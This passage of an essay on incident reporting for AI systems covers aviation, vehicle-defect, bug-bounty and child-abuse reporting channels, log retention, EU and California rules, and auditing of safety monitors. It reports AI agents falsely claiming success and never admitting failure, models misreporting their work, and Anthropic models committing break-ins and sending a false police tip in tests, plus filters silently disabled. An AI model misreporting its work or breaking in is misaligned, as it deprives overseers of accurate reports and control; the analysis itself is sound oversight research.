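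A provider would also need to agree with regulators beforehand on what the results would be used for. NASA's team spent years studying how pilots remember events, but never persuaded the FAA that the pilots' answers would be useful.

### What a few accounts can reveal

Defenders of incident reports can accept that most people never report harm, because a few reports are enough to discover it. If an AI system gave a million wrong notice periods a week, and only one in 10,000 led to a useful report, there would still be 100 useful reports a week. Similarly, according to Health Data Management's *Survey*, American hospital administrators knew that their reporting systems gave an incomplete picture of how often harm occurred, but kept using them mainly because they valued staff accounts.

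The few who report may also understand the harm unusually well. Someone who has come out of a delusion can describe how the chatbot drew them in, which people still in one can't do. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier anecdotal reports of dependence and delusions as background to their study, so here too individual accounts came before the study's count.

This reply works only for harms that at least a few people eventually recognise, which excludes gradual changes that no individual could trace to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that agreed with people's views with a neutral one that had the same instructions on tone and style. Someone who experienced the effect in the title might find their friends more tiring than they did last year, but they could think of many explanations and couldn't know how they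 would have felt if they had used the neutral chatbot.

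## Can machines read the reports?

Software can now read incident reports cheaply, so a shortage of human readers may not rule out collecting them for a chatbot with a billion users. A shortage of readers may not be the main reason that overloaded reporting systems miss things, either.

### One screener for 330 complaints a day

American drivers can report suspected defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls. DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015), an audit by the transport department's watchdog, reports that nearly 78,000 complaints arrived in 2014, or about 330 per working day, and that one employee screened them all. That employee spent about half the day on other duties, which left less than a minute for each complaint. The employee passed about one in ten to eight specialised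 screeners, and the rest might get no further review. Ditlow (2015), in *Statement of CAS Executive Director Clarence Ditlow*, called the initial screening no more than "sorting the mail".

The auditors were investigating how NHTSA had missed a faulty ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars. A bump from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

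Drivers had described the fault early and well. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had cut out three times after a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour. NHTSA's contractors filed this under "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch", among other wrong codes. GM filed one employee's account of the fault under engine cooling, another's under electrical, and a service bulletin about it under steering, so a search by category would have found only some of the records.

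More readers would have helped, but probably not enough. In February 2007, Wisconsin state police reported on a fatal crash in a Chevrolet Cobalt. The investigating trooper had searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints of Cobalts switching off while moving, and concluded that a slipped key had probably kept the air bags from deploying. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the trooper's report that year, and neither noted the connection. One of them noticed that the car's data recorder showed the key in the "accessory" position, but blamed the air bags' failure on the delay between the first and last impacts.

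So NHTSA had the narratives, the log and a correct explanation linking them, but its staff lacked knowledge of air bags. Officials said they had been uncertain when the bags were supposed to deploy, and three of the screeners assigned to air bags had no training in them.

NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* add up to about 76,000 complaints for the year to March 2026, a volume that has hardly changed. But a first reading of the complaints is now far cheaper. At Clio's 2024 price, software could summarise and group a year of them for less than $40.

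### What a language model does with a report

Finding duplicate reports is a sensible first task. The software turns each narrative into an embedding, as Clio does with conversations, and finds unusually close pairs. A model then checks whether the date, place and details match in both accounts. The matching criteria must be strict, because different incidents can sound alike. Several Cobalt owners described nearly identical events, and criteria that were too loose could have merged five complaints into one, destroying the evidence that the fault kept happening.

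The next step is coding, in which the model reads the narrative and assigns standard terms to it, whatever box the reporter ticked. For example, it would be unlikely to file a complaint that says "my knee hit the keys" under headlights. Ignoring the boxes would be a large improvement, because NHTSA's screener estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong parts of the car.

Accounts of the same fault can be hard to group because they may not be similar. Some GM drivers wrote about engines that stalled and others about air bags that stayed shut. Clustering by wording would probably have produced two groups, and only someone who knew that turning the key disables the air bags could have connected them. Oza, Stephens and colleagues (2022) make the same point about pilots' reports in *Assessing Several Non-Traditional Data Sources for Value in Aviation Safety*. Pilots describe what they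 observed, which may be only a symptom, and an expert in human factors can recognise a common cause behind events they described differently. Current language models can explain how air bags work and might well make the connection, but someone would have to prompt them to compare causes instead of wording.

A model can also rank reports by novelty, measuring how much each one differs from every existing group. This would have put the first ignition complaint near the top of the list and the fiftieth near the bottom, so the software should also flag groups that are growing. Ranking by severity has the weakness already seen in England, where a near miss counts as harmless.

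Models may be most useful for drafting follow-up questions. One complaint from June 2005 said only that a crash had destroyed a Cobalt and injured someone, and that the air bags hadn't deployed. NHTSA also needed to know which part of the car took the impact. About a quarter of complaints had too little information to show whether there was a safety problem. Neither people nor models can recover details missing from a complaint, but a model could draft questions about them while the driver was still filling in the form.

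The questions would need careful wording, because Oza and colleagues warn that an account changes each time the reporter replays the event. "Did anything else in the car stop working?" is safer than "Had the key moved?", because the second could lead someone who never noticed a loose key to remember one.

### Tests on real safety reports

*Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, on medical incident reports from the Västmanland region of Sweden. The researchers refined their instructions to the model using 2,434 reports that pharmacists had sorted by hand. For the test, the model and two pharmacists separately classified 200 reports by whether they concerned medication. The model matched the pharmacists' consensus on 192 of them, or 96% (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 98.3%). Of the other eight, the model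 classified five as medication problems when the pharmacists didn't, and missed three that the pharmacists identified.

That is good enough to send most reports to the right department. But the 96% depends on the mix of reports. If only 40 of the 200 concerned medication, three misses would mean that the model overlooked about one in 13. It was also much less accurate at choosing the right subcategory, at 76.5%. At that rate, it would put about 750,000 of England's 3.2 million reports a year in the wrong subcategory. Newer models would presumably do better, but success in one Swedish region may not carry over to other places, because narrative notes vary significantly from one institution to another, according to *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture*.

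Finding causes is closer to what NHTSA's staff failed to do. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models the background and overview of 19 published incidents in cancer radiotherapy and asked them to identify root causes, draw lessons and suggest actions. The study assessed the answers using experts' judgments and automated measures of similarity. In aviation, *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) uses a trained model to code human errors in accident reports, and *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses models to generate hazard scenarios from ASRS reports.

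Samples this small can't show how models handle rare failures, which are the main reason to read narratives. A problem that appears in one report in 1,000 had only an 18% chance of turning up among the 200 Swedish reports. A model that made no mistakes on 19 incidents could still have a true error rate of about 15%.

Past disasters are a poor test of whether a model can find a danger in incident reports. A model asked to find the danger in NHTSA's complaints from 2005 was almost certainly trained on accounts of the GM recall. Researchers could instead invent a fault, write a dozen accounts of it in different words, hide them among 100,000 real reports and check whether the model groups them.

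### What anonymity costs

NASA consulted the public in 2025 on renewing its aviation and railway reporting systems and received 640 comments. One commenter recommended using language models to summarise reports and understand the safety issues in them. Another warned that automated processing "that cannot guarantee anonymous reporting without traceability" would probably harm safety. NASA replied that it and the FAA were considering a mobile-friendly form with adaptive questions and "enhanced processing techniques", if resources allowed.

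The second commenter had a point, because a model that helped ASRS analysts with their follow-up calls would have to work on reports that still had names attached. Removing the names may not be enough to keep the reports anonymous. Oza and colleagues complain that ASRS records are hard to join to flight data because they lack the aircraft's registration, the location and the exact time, but those omissions also protect the pilot. A model that could match a vague narrative to one flight would be as useful to an employer looking for someone to blame as it would be to an analyst.

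Adaptive questions avoid part of this problem because the reporter answers them before sending the report, so nobody has to call back. NASA could also use a small model to keep the reports on its own computers. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) tests one that would fit on ordinary hardware. But pilots would still have to believe NASA's assurances, and those who don't will stop submitting reports.

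### When software writes the reports

Machines that make reports easier to read also make them easier to write. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Outsiders who find a security flaw in it send a written report to a small team, which used to pay for real discoveries.

In the first half of 2025, the curl team received about two reports a week. According to Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, about 20% were AI-generated junk and only 5% described a real vulnerability (Slashdot, *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop*, 2025). LWN reports that Stenberg added a box where reporters had to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January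 2026.

Then the junk reports disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, that nearly all were written with AI, and that 15% to 16% were genuine. Soon more than one arrived each day, according to *ignore the slop*. In 2025, two reports a week, with 5% of them genuine, meant one real vulnerability every ten weeks. One report a day, with 15% genuine, means about one a week, and each needs a patch, an advisory and a discussion with whoever found it.

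The team stopped accepting reports for all of July. Since October 26, it has required reporters to file low- and medium-severity problems in public, where others can help assess them. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg blames an "avalanche" of reports for the change.

A filter for false reports would therefore have solved curl's problem in 2025 but not in 2026. Ranking by severity would help more, since the team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below "high". But Stenberg finds that AI, like human reporters, is still bad at judging severity and at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl's code, of which the team accepted one.

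Some of these reports are extremely valuable. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl in years, found with the company's scanning tool. The curl team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release two weeks earlier. If the report had come in July, it would have waited until August 3.

The team could move that fast because the report included a reproducer, a program that triggers the fault on demand. Someone who receives a reproducer doesn't have to decide whether the writer is honest or competent. Most complaints about chatbots include nothing as good, and the nearest substitute is a copy of the conversation.

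Machine writing also makes fluent detail weaker evidence that a reporter was careful. Stenberg now gets very detailed duplicates, and asks reporters to begin with a short paragraph of their own to check that they understand the problem. If a thousand tenants asked the same chatbot to write up their complaints, the accounts would sound alike whether or not the events were similar, so an analyst couldn't treat the resemblance as evidence of a common fault.

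### A million reports from one company

In the United States, companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The table uses the 2025 breakdown from NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), where most figures are rounded minimums.

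| What the AI-related reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse material with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell how it was used | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from uploads and prompts | 30,000 |
| Material in training data, from other reports | 12,000 |
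| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

About 73% of the total therefore gave investigators nothing to act on. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that an NCMEC official said nothing could be done with Amazon's reports, and that Amazon replied it lacked the data to file an actionable one. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the same official said the other companies' AI-related reports did include usable information.

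Most of Amazon's reports were also wrong. Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 reports, and they confirmed 4,376, or one in 251. It retracted the rest and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material. These numbers illustrate harm A. Amazon had scanned "billions" of items. If that means two billion, a false-positive rate of about one in 2,000 would account for all the mistakes.

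These reports were a classifier's flags sent through a channel for reports. Amazon's photo service also uses software, but people check its matches, and it reported 21,437 images in the year. If the sender doesn't spend time checking flags before sending them, the recipient has to, and the recipient here also handles cases of children in immediate danger. American police officers say they still have to review unusable tips by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*.

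People's own accounts could easily be overlooked in a queue like this. Of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, about 170,000 came from the public, and 5,700 of those came directly from victims, or roughly one in every 3,700 reports overall. A provider that accepts both automated flags and narratives should probably keep them in separate queues.

NCMEC also divides the work well between people and software. Of the 29.4 million images companies sent in 2025, only 48% were unique. Analysts label an image once, and software recognises exact copies by a digital fingerprint, so staff can concentrate on new material. Narratives have no such fingerprint, but a similar arrangement could work if people read the first few accounts of a problem and a model matched later ones to it. NCMEC reports that Amazon's submissions improved significantly in early 2026, which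 suggests that telling a bulk sender what its reports lack can help more than reading them faster.

### AI systems that report their own errors

An AI agent usually ends a task by writing a short account of what it did. *CURA* (2026) compares these accounts with the results for two agents that operate a computer, on the same 361 tasks.

| | Agent using qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
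| Tasks actually completed | 290 | 113 |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of success | 64 | 118 |
| Admissions of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims of success were right 81% of the time and the weaker agent's 45%. But the stronger agent failed 71 times and never admitted it. The weaker agent admitted failing 142 times, and at least 125 of those admissions must have been correct, because it completed only 17 tasks without claiming success.

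*CURA* concludes that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble. Two agents with different designs are too few to establish that, but they do show that an operator can't assume that if one agent reports trouble candidly, the next will too.

Developers have tried to train models to be more candid. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. This training also led the models to admit hidden objectives in tests where they had them. Anthropic found that training for honesty in ordinary chat can also improve self-reporting. *Split Personality Training* itself puts an honest second persona in an add-on that stays off while the main model works, so that training the persona can't alter the main model's behaviour.

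Rewarding models for admitting errors could produce empty admissions, like Mythos Preview's excessive disclaimers. Even sincere admissions would be numerous. A chatbot that had a billion conversations a week and reported a possible error in one of every 10,000 would produce 100,000 reports a week, nearly as many as ASRS receives in a year.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) checks the claims in coding agents' reports against logs of the preceding work, which it treats as the standard. An agent's account of its work is therefore useful mainly for triage. If an agent reported, "I may have given the wrong notice period," an analyst would know which transcript to open and could then check the answer against the law.

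A model's explanation of why it acted may add information that isn't in the log. *Split Personality Training* cites experiments suggesting that models have some privileged access to information about themselves, and that what they report is causally connected to their internal states. If so, the explanation is useful somewhat as a pilot's account of an incident is. But Anthropic relied too heavily on its models' written reasoning when it first explained the break-ins, so an analyst should treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis to test. Even an accurate explanation wouldn't show whether the tenant lost the deposit.

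## Who can see the logs?

Suppose the tenant loses the deposit eight months after asking the chatbot about notice periods, and writes to the provider. An analyst needs the conversation to check the tenant's report. If the tenant deleted the conversation or used a temporary chat, it is almost certainly gone, and the tenant's report is the only evidence left.

Software can search only stored conversations, and only whoever holds them can run the search. Supporters of individual reports can therefore argue for them without claiming that reporters are especially perceptive.

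### How long the records last

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules for most kinds of use. The table shows the normal periods in late 2026, from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's guide for developers, and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Kind of conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
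| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary or "incognito" chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans |
| Other companies' software calling the model | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

Both companies keep some material longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic keeps conversations for up to two years if its software flags them as breaking its rules. It may also keep conversations for up to five years, with identifying details removed, if the user lets it train models on them. An analyst could include these de-identified copies in a count but probably couldn't match one to the tenant's complaint.

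The argument is weaker for ordinary chatbot use, because many people never delete their conversations and the provider can often look back years. It is stronger for temporary chats and traffic from other companies' software, where a classifier has to find a problem within about a month. That is plenty of time if somebody has already defined the problem, but if nobody thinks of the right question for six months, the old conversations will have been deleted.

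Anthropic found the false police tip 72 days after its model sent it, and the January break-in after about seven months. It could still find them because both were in its own test records. Under the normal 30-day rule for business traffic, both transcripts would have been deleted by then unless something had flagged them.

When a user presses Anthropic's thumbs-down button or submits a bug report, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. A complaint made promptly can therefore preserve the evidence an analyst will need later, even if the complaint is only a sentence long.

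### Records that stay with business customers

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let another company store their conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer some of them *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI makes customers who choose this responsible for any moderation and reporting that the law requires.

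In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a standard option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as an espionage campaign spread over weeks, becomes visible only when software examines many requests together.

Many companies in regulated industries found the new rule hard to accept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI began testing an alternative with early customers in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across conversations kept in the customer's own storage, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

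Anthropic announced its own version in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends flags straight to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the newest widely available models with zero retention while they wait for the system.

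These designs protect confidential records while allowing searches for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen credentials. They are much less useful for finding unfamiliar failures. OpenAI could count alerts by category, but it couldn't discover a new kind of bad medical advice from a category and a severity score.

A company that uses the model could discover a fault, but would see only its own share of the cases. Suppose 200 companies each have 500,000 conversations a week with the same model, and a fault occurs in one conversation in a million. There would be about 100 cases a week in total, but each company would see only one every two weeks on average, and might reasonably treat it as a fluke. Somebody would have to combine the companies' findings. A bank, for example, could share short written reports more easily than its customers' conversations.

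### Private machines and people outside the conversation

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer normally sends the developer nothing. Any transcript stays on that computer, so the developer learns of a failure only if the user reports it, preferably with the conversation attached. The report may be easier to check than a complaint about ChatGPT, because a downloaded model doesn't change unless its user changes it. An analyst can run the same version years later, though it may give a different answer.

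People who never used the system don't have an account or a copy of the conversation, even if the provider has a complete log, and they may not know that AI was involved. The Philadelphia police couldn't tell that a model had written the tip in their spam folder. A rejected loan applicant may know only that the bank turned down the application.

People who can't see the logs may still have information that the provider lacks. A company that notices strange traffic on its servers knows the time and an internet address, and the provider could search its agents' logs for both. If a reporting form required a link to a conversation, the company couldn't submit a report, and neither could relatives who have noticed a change in somebody but have never seen the chats.

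Keeping records for longer wouldn't help with harm that happens after the conversation, such as the tenant's lost deposit.

### Eleven months of missing flags

Logs can also fail in a way that makes everything look normal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on conversations with contractors hired to give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report.

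An internal setting had switched off the filters. It had also switched off the recording of flagged traffic, so reviewers received no warnings. The number of warnings would have been zero whether or not anyone had asked anything dangerous.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could run the check afterwards. It had the model Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' limits. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered knowledge that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes.

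Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review is fairly good evidence for that, but the model had apparently flagged all 92 transcripts that staff read. If so, staff couldn't tell from them how many dangerous transcripts the model had missed.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is the right worry, because such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, hadn't considered the contractors' systems as a source of risk.

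This episode is a good argument for keeping raw records, since the company couldn't have investigated without them. It also shows why a provider needs a source of information independent of its own monitoring. Any of the 50,000 contractors might have noticed the model answering a question it normally refused. They may have assumed this was intended, and it's unclear whether any of them said anything.

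In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a separate problem on the same systems. A few contractors had been using models, including Mythos Preview, beyond their assigned work, and their access had lasted several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### What the law makes companies disclose

A reporting law can produce narratives, counts or access to logs, and these are useful for different things. The main European and Californian rules provide a fair number of narratives, a few counts and very little access to logs.

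Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) lists what counts as serious: death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The draft reporting form has five sections, so each report is a structured narrative.

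The Commission's draft guidance is also meant to preserve evidence. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. An organisation using the system must tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours of identifying it.

An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, but not Article 73. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Going by the wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet. The duty therefore probably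 has little practical effect until December 2027.

Another part of the Act, Article 55, already covers the companies behind the largest chatbots. Since August 2, 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Commission has published a template for these reports too, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

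The Act also gives authorities some access to logs. Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months and hand them over when an authority makes a reasoned request. This requirement covers only logs the provider controls, and these needn't contain whole conversations. It is also in the postponed part of the Act, and wouldn't normally apply to a general chatbot that gave a tenant bad advice.

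California's SB 53 deals with much larger dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Since January 2026, developers of the most capable models have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

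SB 53 also lets the public report incidents. A report gives the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. This is close to a narrative report, but few members of the public could explain why something they saw met the legal definition. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year.

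California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs over many conversations. From July 1, 2027, their operators must report an annual count of the times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the counts without personal information.

SB 243 doesn't require operators to publish the number of users or conversations, although they must already know it. Adding that denominator would take almost no work and make the figures far more useful. The figures still wouldn't show whether anyone followed the advice to call a crisis line.

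| Rule | Narratives | Counts | Access to logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers to national authorities | None required | Authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers to the AI Office | None required | Not automatic |
| California SB 53 | Developers and the public to the state | Yearly summary from 2027 | None |
| California SB 243 | Descriptions of procedures only | Crisis referrals, from July 2027 | None |

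Another European change in 2026 could widen access to logs. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act. EU rules on such actions allow a court to order a company to disclose evidence once the organisation has shown enough to support its case. Injured individuals can also sue under SB 243 and may obtain logs in the process. Both routes require someone to notice the harm and find a lawyer, so they depend as much as a complaint form does on how noticeable the harm is.

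A court can also order a company to keep records that few people can see. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI stored these chats separately and let only a few legal and security staff access them. The order didn't cover business customers with zero data retention.

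### The privacy objection

Providers argue that wider access would harm the people it was meant to protect. OpenAI said the preservation order conflicted with its privacy commitments to users, and Altman suggested that conversations with AI should have legal protection similar to that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. This objection is serious because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and removing a name from a long conversation may not stop a relative or colleague from recognising the writer.

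Companies can publish totals and selected cases instead. Clio's minimum group sizes let Anthropic release findings about many conversations without exposing any one person's. Anthropic also publishes regular figures on abuse and government requests for data, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Outsiders learn things from these publications that they couldn't learn from any collection of complaints.

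But the company chooses what to count, how to define it and when to stop publishing it. OpenAI, for example, doesn't seem to have updated its public estimates of psychosis and suicidal planning. A company that publishes selected cases may also leave out the most informative ones.

In one example, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check a draft of the company's risk report for omissions. The model objected that Anthropic had entirely removed an incident, which it described as among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models were aligned. It suggested that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Someone who read only the published report could not have judged whether the omission mattered.

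### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can often confirm a repeatable fault by asking the model questions themselves. The Youth AI Safety Institute used this method to find that linked parents received no alerts. Researchers can also collect transcripts that users donate, or survey people about what happened later. These methods don't show how often a fault occurs in the provider's traffic, because volunteers and test accounts aren't a random sample of users.

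Outsiders also can't confirm that a company has searched its records thoroughly. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs of the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests and didn't get them. In a September letter, Casar (2026) called the company's assurance that its safeguards for public products would have prevented the behaviour "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate". Casar also asked whether the three incidents disclosed in July were the only ones. Anthropic had found a fourth in August.

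Giving a few trusted reviewers access is a reasonable compromise. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic to examine the company's February conclusion that its models posed very little risk by automating research. METR said it didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion, even though a reviewer who depends on a company for access might hesitate to criticize it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request an outside review of the August report, but it hadn't done so when the report came out.

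An auditor could measure part of a monitoring system without reading any user's conversations. With the provider's agreement, the auditor could have actors hold 200 conversations containing a defined harm, spread across ordinary-looking accounts, and ask which ones the classifier had flagged. If the classifier caught 160, its sensitivity on that kind of conversation would be about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 85%. The measured sensitivity would have been zero if the setting that silenced Anthropic's warnings had been on.

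Measuring the false-positive rate with actors would take more work. At a rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 harmless conversations would produce only about ten false flags, and actors' conversations might not resemble real ones. The provider could instead let a few auditors read a random sample of flagged transcripts under strict confidentiality. If nobody had defined a harm, the auditor wouldn't know what to ask the actors to say.
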